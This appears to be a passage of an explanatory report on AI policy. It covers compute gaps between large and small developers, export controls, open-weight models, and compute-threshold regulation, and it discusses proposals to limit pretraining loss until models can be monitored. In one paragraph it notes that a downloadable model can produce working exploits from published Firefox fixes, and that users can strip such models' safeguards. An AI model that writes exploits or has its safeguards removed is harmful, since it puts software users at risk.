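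Secrecy would also hurt the small developer in *Meek Models*. If its methods improve only 1.67-fold a year, half the leader's gain on a logarithmic scale, the gap in loss peaks at 0.34 after about four years. After ten years the gap is still 0.21, slightly more than its peak when both developers share everything. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on bounded measures still closes eventually, as long as some progress reaches everyone. Methods that work best at large scale have about the same effect as a faster-growing budget for the leader.

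Developers need more than money to get a large cluster. In 2026 cloud providers committed almost all new capacity to customers who could sign contracts of up to five years. Chinese developers also face US export controls, and Nvidia doesn't sell them the racks of 72 linked GPUs that suit very large models. They can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, but American companies are building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. In Epoch AI's data, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. It could widen faster if the leaders' own models start to speed up their research substantially.

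There is also good evidence that small developers can keep up. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the best models don't always need the largest machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier models within a year. A small developer can also download a model that is a few months behind the frontier and adapt it, instead of training its own.

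That last option is probably the main benefit of the steady lag for developers without hundreds of millions of dollars, but it lasts only as long as a few large companies keep releasing their models. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then moved towards closed ones, and later said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has been leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

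### Rules aimed at a few large developers

If the largest developers find new abilities first, they also find the dangerous ones first. Pilz and colleagues infer that governments can, for a time, address the most severe risks by overseeing a handful of companies. They want those companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and tell governments what they find, so that others can prepare before those abilities spread. A leading developer could use its better model to repair software flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment.

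This works less well where attack is easier than defence, as it may be in biology. It also fails if the danger comes from a cheap, specialised model. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training the first AlphaFold took only 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $160 at March 2026 rental prices.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only large developers have an ability a "governance window". As the window closes, rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute stop covering some models with that ability. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a model as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 FLOP after 2.2 years. IT之家 reports that Anthropic once supported 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulation but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, because capable models can fall below the higher threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro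 would fall just below even the lower threshold.

Lowering the threshold also covers more developers, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $16 million. Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and other steps that the rules often leave out. backslashN worries that this undermines proposals for international agreements, many of which would work by monitoring large clusters.

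One alternative is to limit performance directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. Such limits would also bind only the companies that adopt them.

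Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls have the same weakness as compute thresholds. Controls can preserve a lead where more performance is always useful, but if a fixed level of performance is enough to do harm, they only delay a rival whose hardware and methods keep improving.

The time gained from early access depends on the lag, which is now about half a year in computer security. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Anyone can download such a model, and Semafor notes that users can remove its safeguards. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote *Meek Models*, says in a slide presentation that theft is a risk even when only large developers can train the best models, because running a stolen model costs much less than training one.

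A pause by the leading developers would have the same limit. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous ability. If the leaders paused for longer than the lag, followers could catch up, though perhaps more slowly than before, because they would have no new models to learn from.
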